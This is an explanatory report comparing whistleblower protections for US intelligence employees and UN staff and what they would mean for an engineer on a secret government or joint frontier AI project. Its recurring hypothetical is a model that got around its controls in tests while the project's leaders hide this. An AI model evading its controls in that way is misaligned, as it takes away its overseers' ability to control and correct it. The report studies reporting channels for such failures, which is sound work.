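# Whistleblower protection for US intelligence personnel and United Nations staff, and what it implies for a frontier AI project

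## Who reports misconduct, to whom, and how the two systems can be compared

Whistleblower protection is the set of laws and workplace rules that forbid an organization to punish people who report misconduct inside it. In the United States the idea goes back to 1778, when the Second Continental Congress resolved that everyone in the service of the states had a duty to inform Congress "or other proper authority" of fraud and misconduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). Ordinary employment law now protects most employees, who can complain to a labor authority and eventually to a court if they lose a job over a report. Employees of US intelligence agencies and staff of the United Nations cannot rely on that law. Congress has set up separate channels for intelligence employees, and the UN runs its own for its staff.

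The experience of US intelligence personnel and UN staff bears on how whistleblowers might fare in a secret government project to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Suppose an engineer on such a project learns that its leaders are hiding something dangerous, such as tests in which a model got around its controls. No project of this kind exists yet, so there is no record of whom she could tell or what would happen to her afterward. If one government ran the project under its secrecy laws, she would be in roughly the position of an intelligence employee. If several governments ran it through an international organization, her position would be closer to that of a UN official. People have reported misconduct from both positions for decades, and some of their cases are documented.

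### The basic terms

A whistleblower is an insider who reports misconduct in an organization to someone, inside or outside it, who can act on the report. An accountant in a ministry who tells its auditors that a contractor is billing for work it never did is a whistleblower, even if she never talks to a journalist.

A protected disclosure is a report that meets the rules' conditions on content, recipient and manner, so that the person who made it may not be punished for it. The rules will normally protect the accountant if she hands the false invoices to the auditors, but probably not if she exposes the same fraud by posting the ministry's whole payments database online. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, identifies two conditions in most existing laws: the report must concern a suitable topic, and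 the whistleblower must follow the established procedure. Under the US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the suitable topics are violations of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee need not be right, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. Mere disagreement with a lawful policy decision does not qualify.

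The choice of topics matters a good deal for AI. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws focus on breaches of the law, but a developer that violates its own safety policy by releasing a model may break no law.

Retaliation, which US law calls reprisal, is harm done to someone because they reported. If the accountant's manager hears of her report and moves her to a post with no duties, that is retaliation. If he had decided on the move a month before she reported, it is not, although it may feel the same to her. Most disputes are about whether the report caused the harm. Managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone, so the cause has to be inferred from timing and circumstance. Under the 1989 Act, an employee has to prove only that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the decision against her.

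### Why ordinary employment law does not apply

The 1989 Act lets most federal employees have retaliation claims decided outside their own agency. An employee whose manager demotes her after she reports misconduct can go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates these claims across the government. If the office drops the case or 120 days pass, she can take the claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board herself. The board can order the agency to repair the harm and can discipline the manager. She can appeal the board's decision to a federal court.

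Intelligence employees do not have this path. Congress excluded the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by name. The President can add any other agency or unit if he determines, before the disputed personnel action, that its principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which contained the first procedures to protect agency whistleblowers, already left out the intelligence agencies, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) noted. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, now prohibits reprisals in most of these agencies. The two statutes that protect contractors' employees elsewhere in government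 also do not apply to intelligence elements, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026).

Secrecy sets this work apart from other government jobs. Information is classified when an authorized official marks it as harmful to national security if it gets out. *Executive Order 13526*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets three levels of classification. The highest, Top Secret, is for information whose unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage". Information stays classified after a leak, so an employee may not discuss a secret merely because a newspaper has printed it. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Intelligence employees cannot work without one, so officials can end a career by withdrawing a clearance, without dismissing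 the employee. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that a campaign of firings and clearance revocations is teaching intelligence staff that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. She is a former CIA analyst who says that the administration fired her from the National Security Council in 2025, so she has both inside knowledge and a grievance.

UN staff face a different barrier, legal immunity, which keeps an international organization and its officials' official acts out of national courts. The UN's immunity rests on the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. In *About the System*, a notice to staff, the UN accepts that because its employees cannot take workplace disputes to local courts, it has a responsibility to give them a fair internal system of justice.

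*Brzak v. United Nations*, decided in 2010 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, shows how far the immunity reaches. Cynthia Brzak worked in Geneva for the UN refugee agency. She complained that its head, Ruud Lubbers, had touched her improperly at a meeting in 2003. The UN's internal investigators, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), confirmed her complaint and recommended that the UN discipline him. On her account, Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, disregarded the finding and eventually exonerated Lubbers. Brzak and Nasr Ishak, a colleague who had helped her, alleged that officials then manipulated her work assignments and denied him promotions. They sued, arguing that the UN's internal procedures were so inadequate that it had in effect waived its immunity. The court held that under the treaty only an express waiver counts. It also held three former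 officials immune for their personnel decisions, since managing an office was part of their official functions. Brzak could still bring one claim, for battery, in a state court, where Lubbers could again plead immunity.

Her criticism of the internal procedures was not eccentric. In 2006 an expert panel had called the UN's justice system "outmoded, dysfunctional, ineffective and lacking in independence", a verdict that the UN's own Internal Justice Council later repeated. The UN replaced that system in July 2009 with two tribunals of independent judges. The immunity did not depend on the improvement. In 2025 a federal district court again followed *Brzak* when it upheld the immunity of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025). (The firm had represented the UN in *Brzak*.)

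UN staff also owe a loyalty that national employees do not. As international civil servants, they answer to their organization and not to any government, including their own. On joining, they promise to carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", according to UN Today's *Independence and impartiality of international civil servants*. The latest version of the UN system's Standards of Conduct, reproduced in the International Training Centre of the ILO's *Human Resources questions* (2025), requires that staff, including those on loan from a government, "neither seek nor receive instructions from any Government". Staff who disagree with their organization's position on a controversial matter comply with the standards if they express the disagreement respectfully and only through internal channels. The General Assembly approved this version with effect from January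 1, 2026, according to *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System* (Garwe, 2026). The duty of loyalty can be awkward for a whistleblower, because the government whose people are at fault may be the only body able to stop them, yet reporting to that government can look disloyal, as it did to the superiors of Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, in 2014.

An AI project would not automatically inherit either position. If the US government placed one in a civilian department, the 1989 Act would presumably apply until the President designated the project an intelligence unit. While it applied, the Act would protect an engineer who took classified material to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or to the Office of Special Counsel, but not one who gave it to the press. It would protect disclosure to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community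 had classified the material and the material revealed no intelligence sources or methods. A joint project's immunity would depend on the treaty its founders signed. A separate US law gives designated international organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which has exceptions.

### Four tests

Because the rules differ so much in form, a comparison needs questions that apply equally to a CIA analyst, a UN official and an engineer on an AI project:

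1. Does the report reach someone independent of the accused?
2. Does that person have the power to act?
3. Does the reporter keep job, clearance and liberty?
4. Does the misconduct stop?

Independence is easiest to lose when the accused runs the organization. In May 2025 someone filed a classified complaint accusing Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, of misconduct. The acting inspector general judged the allegations not credible. The complainant could still take them to Congress, but needed Gabbard's directions on how to do so. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group that wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, says the complaint was locked away for eight months, until press coverage forced its release to Congress. The complaint may well have been weak, but requiring directions from the accused is a design fault either way.

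Investigators can be independent and still lack the power to discipline anyone. In Brzak's case, the OIOS investigators found against the head of an agency, so judging by their report, they were independent enough. But they could only recommend discipline, and someone else decided whether to impose it.

The third test combines three kinds of loss because the two groups are exposed to them differently. A US intelligence employee who takes classified material outside official channels risks prosecution under the Espionage Act as well as dismissal. Most UN staff mainly risk losing their jobs. UN Today's *The evolving nature of the UN justice system* explains that reinstatement is optional even when a staff member wins their case, and that compensation generally cannot exceed two years' net base salary. AI engineers might fear dismissal less than either group, since private companies compete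 to hire them, but that would not protect them from a criminal charge.

What happens to the reporter does not determine whether the misconduct stops. A disclosure can end the abuse even if it ruins the person who made it, and nobody may act on a well-protected employee's report. Speed also matters. If the danger is a model that the project plans to put into use next month, a year-long inquiry has failed, however fair it was.

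### What each kind of evidence can establish

The text of the rules shows whom an employee may approach and what a manager may not do to her, but not whether anyone knows or follows the rules. In 2012 Congress required agencies to include a statement of whistleblower rights in their nondisclosure agreements. Fourteen years later, a watchdog found that the NSA's agreements did not comply (Wagner 2026, *Watchdog*). An NSA employee who read only the agreement she signed would not have learned about these rights.

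Official statistics count only what reaches an office, in categories that the office chose. The UN Ethics Office, which decides whether a request for protection against retaliation has substance, received 1,777 requests in 2024 and 2,025 in 2025, but these totals do not measure retaliation because they cover all of the office's services. Even a count of retaliation complaints alone would be ambiguous, because a low number can mean that managers behave well or that staff do not trust the office. Surveys can reach people who never complained. During the passage of the 1989 Act, Senator Carl Levin cited two surveys, from 1980 and 1983, in which 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who kept quiet for fear of reprisal rose from 20 percent in the first survey to 37 percent in the second. These figures suggest how much a complaint count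 can miss, but they are more than forty years old and describe the federal workforce at large, so they are no guide to present rates in an intelligence agency.

Individual cases are the best evidence of how a channel breaks down, because they show who passed the complaint to whom and where it stopped. They are very poor evidence of how often it breaks down, because the cases that become known are mostly those that went wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-342* quotes the observation that it is "typical" for employees to take a problem to their supervisors, "expecting to resolve the issue at that level". When the supervisor does resolve it, no inspector general opens a file and no reporter hears of it. People who decide not to speak are just as hard to see. In The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'* (2026), two former officials and a serving one say that some US intelligence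 analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. An analyst who never writes the assessment has nothing to complain about afterward. The known cases therefore make the channels look worse than they are by omitting problems that supervisors resolve, and better than they are by omitting people who stay silent. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

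Rulings carry more weight than one party's account because judges hear both sides, but the judges may be deciding only a narrow question. In *Brzak*, they ruled on immunity without judging whether the alleged conduct had occurred or was wrongful. The decision is therefore strong evidence of how national courts will treat a UN employee's claim, but it provides no evidence about whether officials retaliated against Brzak.

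UN tribunals publish their judgments, while a complaint in an intelligence agency may itself be classified, as the one against Gabbard was. Counting known failures would therefore tend to make the intelligence agencies look better than they are, and no single source will correct for this.

Proposals for protecting insiders at AI developers are the only material written with AI in mind, but they are the least tested. They can identify a gap, such as dangerous conduct that breaks no law. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately did not discuss enforcement or nondisclosure agreements, and an engineer's protection inside a secret project would depend on both.

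## The rules for US intelligence personnel

Intelligence employees have had their own route for taking classified complaints to Congress since 1998, when Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act. The Act set out a procedure for complaints but did not ban retaliation; bans came more than a decade later. Three parallel statutes govern the route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019): one for the CIA's inspector general, one for the inspectors general of other agencies, and one for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The last of these works under the Director of National Intelligence, has authority across all 18 agencies and units of the intelligence community, and receives complaints under 50 U.S.C. § 3033(k)(5).

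### How a complaint reaches Congress

The employee starts by sending the inspector general a written complaint. If she cannot put it in writing, he must record what she tells him, according to the statute's text in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. She can include classified information that she had no clearance to see. Since December 2024 the law has treated such a disclosure as authorized if she follows the security rules, so it does not break her nondisclosure agreement. The change does not allow her to take documents home to build her case. Secret programs usually give each person access to only part of the work, so the rule would help an engineer who came across another team's test results.

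The inspector general may not reveal a whistleblower's name without her consent, unless he decides that the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable or he is telling the Justice Department official who decides whether to prosecute. In a small team, the facts alone may identify her.

The inspector general then has 14 calendar days to judge whether the complaint is an urgent concern and appears credible. Since the 2024 change, the count begins when the employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress, rather than when the complaint arrives. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still describes the older rule, so an employee who relies on it may think the 14 days are running when they have not started. The procedure also depends on her intention to tell Congress. The Office of the Inspector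 General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, describes a complainant who withdrew that intention. The office ended the procedure but went on examining the allegations under its general powers.

If the inspector general finds that the complaint qualifies, he sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Director may add comments but may not withhold it. A complaint that qualifies should therefore reach Congress no more than 21 days after the employee confirms. In 2019 the acting Director withheld a complaint, saying it was not an urgent concern. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2022 has since given inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide that question (Congressional Research Service,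 2022).

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may approach the committees herself. She must first send the Director, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice of her plan, then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and the complaint against Gabbard stalled at this step for months. Section 306 of a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026 would require inspectors general to give the employee security guidance within seven calendar days of learning that she intends to contact the committees, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

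While she waits, the employee may tell any member of the two committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint and when. She may not describe the complaint, but a committee that knows about it can ask the Director why it has not arrived.

The rules are less clear on whether an employee can go to the committees directly when the inspector general decides that a complaint is not an urgent concern. A flow chart in the *Semiannual Report* shows the procedure ending there, with no such option. The statute, however, allows direct contact if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not transmit it accurately to the Director. An employee could argue that this covers a complaint the inspector general kept because he judged it not urgent. She could not ask a court to settle the point, because the statute bars judicial review of anything the inspector general or the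 Director does under the procedure. In practice, a finding that a complaint is not urgent may be harder to get around than a finding that it is not credible.

### What counts as an urgent concern

The main category of urgent concern is a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". Making a false statement to Congress on a material fact about an intelligence activity, or willfully withholding such a fact from Congress, is also an urgent concern. So is reprisal, or the threat of reprisal, for reporting an urgent concern.

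Suppose an AI engineer knows that a model got around its controls in tests, and thinks the project's leaders are wrong to deploy it. The leaders could answer that they have seen the results and accepted the risk, which would make her complaint look like a policy disagreement. Her case is much stronger if they have told the intelligence committees that the model passed its tests, because she is then reporting a false statement to Congress. Her complaint must also concern an intelligence activity, and even a highly secret research program might not be one if it supplied models to many departments.

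The inspector general weighs evidence when deciding whether a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern. One complainant alleged that a former intelligence employee had told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community said this was not an urgent concern, partly because no collection took place and witnesses contradicted the complainant. In another case, the inspector general cited the complainant's lack of first-hand knowledge of what officials intended. More evidence came in after the 14-day review, and the office may still act on it under its other powers.

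The deadline gets a well-documented complaint to Congress quickly, but it can cause a complaint to fail if the proof is in files the employee cannot open. The inspector general may not be able to open them quickly either, because his office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the Director's office and often depends on parts of an agency that the people under investigation may run. His office warns that the resulting delays can affect urgent-concern complaints.

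### Who may use the procedure

The procedure is open to employees of intelligence agencies, people assigned to them, and employees of contractors to the intelligence community. Former employees can use it for events during their employment. Complaint 25-0013-CD, also in the *Semiannual Report*, shows that standing, the legal right to use the procedure, can depend on the employer. The complainant alleged that a defense contractor had used Top Secret material to produce supposedly unclassified reports and sold them to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence", meaning analysis of public information. The inspector general never decided whether this was an urgent concern, because the complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community. He referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

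The same rule could affect staff of an AI company with a defense contract. Standing does not depend on how secret or dangerous the work is. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, contains several intelligence agencies, including the NSA. An engineer who adapted a model for the NSA could therefore probably use the procedure, while a colleague who adapted the same model for Army logistics probably could not. The statute does not settle whether an intelligence contract in one division of a company gives standing to everyone else who works there.

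An engineer without standing could still complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and the statutes that protect contractors' employees outside intelligence work would presumably cover her. She would not have the fixed route to the intelligence committees, with its deadlines. She could gain that route if the President designated her project an intelligence unit.

### The bans on retaliation

President Obama issued the first general ban on retaliation in October 2012. He did so because Congress had still not extended the 1989 Act to intelligence employees, according to Aftergood's *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (2012). Presidential Policy Directive 19, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), forbids managers to punish a protected disclosure by withdrawing access to classified information or by taking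 a personnel action, which can be anything from a dismissal to an order to undergo psychiatric testing. Congress wrote parts of the directive into law in 2014, with separate rules for personnel actions and clearances (Congressional Research Service, *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, 2014).

Section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code protects employees from retaliatory personnel actions for lawful disclosures to a supervisor in their chain of command, the agency head, the Director of National Intelligence, the relevant inspectors general, and the intelligence committees or any of their members. It covers a broader range of subjects than the urgent-concern procedure. These are largely the subjects listed in the 1989 Act, except that mismanagement need not be "gross". The section also protects reports that an employee makes as part of her normal duties. That would matter on an AI project,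 where the people most likely to find a dangerous behavior are testers whose job is to report it.

Since 2018 the same ban has covered contractors' employees. It applies to a contractor that punishes a whistleblower at an agency official's request, but not to one that follows a binding order the official had authority to issue. A note to the statute contains a wider exemption, for dismissals under special powers held by the heads of agencies such as the CIA. Neither the personnel ban nor the clearance ban applies to such a dismissal if the agency head determines that it is "in the interest of the United States" and notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days.

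The burden of proof depends on how the manager retaliated. Section 3234 requires the President to enforce it, as far as possible, through the procedures that apply under the 1989 Act. Under those procedures, once an employee has shown that her disclosure contributed to the decision against her, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. For clearances, section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code keeps the contributing-factor test but lowers the agency's burden to a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Whoever decides must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's own assessment of the security threat. A manager can therefore defend taking away a whistleblower's clearance more easily than dismissing her, though the effect is much the same.

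The agency decides both kinds of claim first. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, an official guide, directs employees who suspect retaliation against their clearance to their own agency's inspector general. The inspector general investigates and reports to the agency head, who makes the decision and may be the person the employee accused. If the employee wins a clearance case, the agency must restore her, as nearly as reasonably possible, to the position she would have held. It may also award back pay and up to $300,000 in damages. If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. If the agency suspends her clearance for up to a year while it investigates her, she cannot appeal the suspension, and the agency head can extend it by certifying that this is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security. While she challenges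 a decision, she may keep her government job if the agency finds that practicable, but she does not keep her access to classified information.

An employee whose claim has failed inside her agency can ask for an External Review Panel under section 3236 of the U.S. Code. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community decides whether to convene one. He normally chairs it and picks two other inspectors general from a list of eleven offices, though never from the agency whose decision is under review. The panel has 270 days to decide whether the agency made a clear error.

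Even if a panel finds retaliation, it can only recommend that the agency head reinstate the employee or reconsider her clearance. The agency head has 90 days to report what he has done, and if he fails to report, the Director tells the President. Each year the inspector general sends the intelligence committees the panels' recommendations and the agencies' responses, so the committees can see when an agency head has refused.

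For a clearance case, these limits add up to 540 days: 180 for the agency's fact-finding, 270 for the panel and 90 for the reply. A case can take longer, because the fact-finding period can be extended and the law does not limit how long the inspector general may take to decide whether to convene a panel.

### What courts can review

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court put security clearance decisions largely beyond review. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine base because the Navy denied him a clearance. The Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the denial was justified. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it, and whether the Navy could have moved Egan to a job without that requirement. The Court based its ruling on the President's constitutional authority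 over classified information. Open Casebook describes clearance decisions as often opaque and difficult to challenge in practice.

Egan was not a whistleblower, and the Navy's reasons for denying him a clearance included his criminal record. But deciding a retaliation claim requires a judge to examine why an agency withdrew a clearance, which *Egan* does not allow. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court therefore refused to let the board hear a claim that the State Department had suspended a clearance to punish whistleblowing.

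The Supreme Court suggested in *Egan* that Congress could provide for more review, but Congress has not done so. Section 3341(j) does not permit judicial review of these decisions or let an employee sue over the merits of one, and Obama's directive creates no right enforceable in court. The main exception is for constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, but not that it failed to meet the standard in the statute that authorized it.

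### Going to the press

The lists of people to whom an employee may make a protected disclosure do not include journalists. The 2012 directive did not authorize anyone to give classified information to the press or the public, as Aftergood noted when it came out. An employee who does so can therefore lose her clearance and her job, and the retaliation rules will not protect her.

An intelligence employee who gives classified information to the press can also go to prison. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully give information relating to the national defense to someone who is not entitled to receive it, with a maximum of ten years for each offense. The Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. In 2018 a federal court sentenced Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for giving a news site one classified report about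 Russian attempts to hack US election systems. An engineer who sent a reporter the test results of a secret military model would risk the same charge, whatever her motive and however dangerous the model.

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, which receives whistleblowers' complaints, also tracks leak cases. A 2017 directive requires intelligence agencies to notify it within seven business days of opening a preliminary inquiry into a suspected leak. The agencies must send a report to the Justice Department even when they see no need to investigate, for example because the information has already spread widely. In serious cases they ask for an FBI investigation. If the FBI or the prosecutors decline the case, the inspector general's office considers an administrative investigation, so an employee who avoids a trial can still face an inquiry at work.

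### How independent the inspectors general are

An employee who stays inside official channels depends on inspectors general at almost every step. The President appoints the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community with the Senate's consent and must choose without regard to political affiliation. Only the President can remove the inspector general, and must first give the intelligence committees at least 30 days' written notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons". The inspector general works under the general supervision of the Director of National Intelligence, who can stop any of the office's investigations by determining that vital national security interests require it. The Director then has seven days to explain this to the committees, so the Director could not lawfully stop an inquiry into a secret AI project without Congress learning of it.

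On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. They included the inspectors general of the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, whose offices are three of the eleven that can supply members of an External Review Panel. Complaint 25-0013-CD later went to the Pentagon's inspector general, among other officials.

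The emails cited "changing priorities". Trump called the firings a common practice and said that some of the inspectors general had not been doing their jobs. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited, in 1981, but Congress did not require 30 days' notice until 2008. In court, the administration's lawyers argued that the Constitution entitles the President to remove these officials and that Congress cannot make him wait.

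Critics answered that the notice period exists so that Congress can object before an inspector general is removed, and that a President who can fire inspectors general without giving reasons can fire them for what they find. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and longtime supporter of inspectors general, asked Trump to explain the dismissals. The critics' argument grew stronger in February 2025, when Trump fired Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US foreign aid agency, the day after Martin's office published a report critical of the administration's dismantling of the agency. The timing does not prove that Trump fired Martin because of the report, but Congress could have examined Trump's reasons if he had given them.

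In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the January firings had broken the law. She did not reinstate the officials, because Trump could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the law can delay a determined President by about a month. The 21-day process for getting a credible urgent concern to Congress fits within that time, but a review by an External Review Panel may take 270 days.

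## The rules for United Nations staff

The UN's whistleblower rules come from the Secretary-General, who heads the organization's staff, rather than from a legislature. The Secretary-General issues them as a bulletin and can replace them with another. António Guterres replaced them twice in 2017. In January, his first month in office, he issued the UN's *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), which abolished a bulletin from 2005. In November he issued a wider version, which is still in force. Its symbol is ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, and its French text is the UN's *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (2017).

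### Who and what the bulletin covers

The bulletin protects staff on any type of contract, interns, UN Volunteers, and individual contractors and consultants. Guterres added the contractors and consultants in November 2017. That January, he had given a working group until June 30 to study the question, according to UN News' *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy* (2017). Employees of the UN's suppliers get much less protection. A UN manager who retaliates against a supplier's employee may face discipline, but the employee does not qualify for protection from the Ethics Office. A joint AI project would probably rent its computing power from private companies, and their engineers would have less protection than the project's own staff under rules like these.

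The bulletin governs the Secretariat, the UN's central administration, which has about 35,000 staff. Many UN agencies have their own policies, including UN Women's *Protection Against Retaliation Policy* (2024) and *Protection against Retaliation* (2022) at UNOPS, which manages projects for the rest of the UN. Neha Dubey, in a note for a federation of international civil servants' associations, describes the bulletin as a minimum standard for the whole UN system, but some employees may not be able to rely on it directly. In one case, according to a UN summary, the Dispute Tribunal accepted that the 2005 bulletin did not directly apply to the man who had invoked it. The founders of a joint AI project would therefore have to adopt a policy, and could make it stronger or weaker than the Secretariat's.

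The bulletin protects reports that UN staff have broken the organization's rules or instructed others to break them. It also protects reports of wrongdoing by anyone that would be "manifestly harmful to the interests, operations or governance" of the UN, and good-faith cooperation with an authorized audit or investigation. Whistleblowers must report in good faith, within six years of learning of the misconduct, and must supply information or evidence to support a reasonable belief that it happened. The bulletin does not protect rumors, and a deliberately false report is itself misconduct.

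The manifest harm category would help an AI engineer, since releasing a dangerous model might break no rule. But her leaders could call her complaint a policy disagreement, as they could in a US project, and the UN Ethics Office's *Protection Against Retaliation* lists disagreeing with management decisions among the activities the policy does not protect.

Speaking frankly at work does not count as whistleblowing. In an article for UN Today, the Ethics Office describes a hypothetical man who corrects his supervisor in front of senior managers. The angry supervisor then refuses him leave. The refusal may be an abuse of authority, which a different policy covers, but the man cannot use the whistleblower procedure because he has not reported misconduct. The office defends this limit by noting that the procedure shifts the burden of proof to the employer and arguing that extending it to every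 workplace quarrel would undermine its purpose.

UN staff must also report breaches of the organization's rules to the officials responsible for acting on them, whereas the US urgent-concern procedure is voluntary. The UN has enforced this duty. When it removed a deputy director of its staff pension fund, the charges included failure to report possible misconduct, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1567* (2025).

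### Whom staff may tell

Inside the UN, a staff member can report misconduct to OIOS, the Assistant Secretary-General for human resources, the head of her department or office, or the person appointed to receive reports of sexual exploitation and abuse. The Ethics Office deals with retaliation and does not accept reports of the misconduct itself. An immediate supervisor is not on the list unless he heads the department or office, so an engineer who warned only her team leader might not have made a protected report, whereas the US rules cover reports to a supervisor. The UN's list also has no counterpart to the congressional intelligence committees, such as a body of member states.

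Staff regulation 1.2(i) forbids UN staff to give unpublished official information to any government, person or other outsider, unless their duties require it or the Secretary-General authorizes it. The UN bulletin makes an exception for a whistleblower who meets all of these conditions:

1. Her report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law.
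2. She cannot use the internal channels. Either she has grounds to believe that the person she should report to will retaliate, or reporting to that person would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence, or she has already reported the same information internally and the UN has not told her in writing, within six months, where the matter stands.
3. She accepts no payment or other benefit for the report.

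The outsider can be anyone, including a journalist or a foreign government, so the written rules give UN staff a protected route to the press that US intelligence employees lack. The Ethics Office says this route is open only under "very specific and limited conditions". Nobody rules in advance on whether a whistleblower meets those conditions, so she has to judge for herself. She learns whether the Ethics Office agrees only if she suffers retaliation and asks for protection.

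The conditions also make no exception for urgent cases. Suppose an engineer on a joint project learns that its leaders will release a dangerous model next month. She trusts OIOS but expects an inquiry to take a year. The threat to public safety satisfies the first condition, but she fails the second, because she fears neither retaliation nor the loss of evidence and has not waited six months for an answer. An engineer who fears her department head may still be told that she should have gone to OIOS. If the first engineer waits the six months, written notice that the matter is still under review may be enough to deny her protection for reporting outside the UN.

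### A procurement-fraud complaint, step by step

The Ethics Office's article in UN Today gives the example of a staff member who reports procurement fraud to OIOS. After OIOS starts interviewing people, she loses her functions and the employees she supervises.

If the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) thinks a report exposes a staff member to retaliation, it can try to prevent this by telling the Ethics Office, with her consent. The Ethics Office can then ask her senior managers to monitor how her superiors treat her. If she still loses her functions, she has six months from then to ask the Ethics Office for protection.

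The Ethics Office first conducts a preliminary review of whether she engaged in a protected activity and whether there is a prima facie case that this activity contributed to the harm. Her report to OIOS was a protected activity. The timing supports a prima facie case, because she lost her functions soon after the interviews began. The office can demand records from any part of the UN, except confidential OIOS files and, without the employee's consent, medical files. The OIOS exception could hurt her, because the fraud file may show when her manager learned who had reported him.

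If the Ethics Office finds a prima facie case, it must refer the matter to OIOS to investigate the alleged retaliation. The Ethics Office can recommend another investigator if OIOS has a conflict of interest. In the meantime, it can recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the decision against the staff member, move her temporarily if she agrees, or put her on special leave with full pay.

OIOS reports its findings to the Ethics Office, which decides whether retaliation occurred. The burden of proof is now on the administration, which must present clear and convincing evidence, as a US agency must when it dismisses a whistleblower. If it fails, the Ethics Office finds that there was retaliation. The administration can succeed by showing that it would have taken her functions away anyway, or that it did not act "for the purpose of punishing, intimidating or injuring" her. A manager who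 admitted that he moved her because of her report, but proved that he only wanted to calm a divided team, could therefore win. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the administration must prove both points. The bulletin uses "or", but the office's reading would protect whistleblowers better.

If the Ethics Office finds retaliation, it recommends remedies to the head of her department, such as cancelling the decision, reinstating her or, if she asks, transferring her away from the manager. The November bulletin added the option of transferring the manager instead. The office can also recommend referring him for possible discipline. The UN must tell her in confidence of any sanction it imposes on him.

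If the Ethics Office finds no prima facie case of retaliation, the staff member can ask the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel to review that decision. The panel consists of the heads of the ethics offices of the Secretariat and the UN's separately administered funds and programs. The alternate chair reviews the file independently and invites comments from her and the administration. The bulletin provides no such review if the Ethics Office finds no retaliation after an investigation by the Office of Internal Oversight Services.

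| Step | Time allowed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review by the Ethics Office | 30 days after it has all the information (a target) | The Ethics Office, which must refer a prima facie case to OIOS |
| Review by the alternate chair | She has 30 days to ask; the review itself has no limit | The Ethics Office, which must carry out the recommendations |
| Interim measures | None set | Nobody; the Secretary-General may decline |
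| OIOS investigation | 120 days (a target) | Nobody; it supplies findings |
| Ethics Office's finding and recommendations | None set | Nobody in management |
| Department head's response | 30 days | The department head must answer but need not agree |
| Secretary-General's response, if the Ethics Office is not satisfied | 30 days | The Secretary-General must answer but need not agree |

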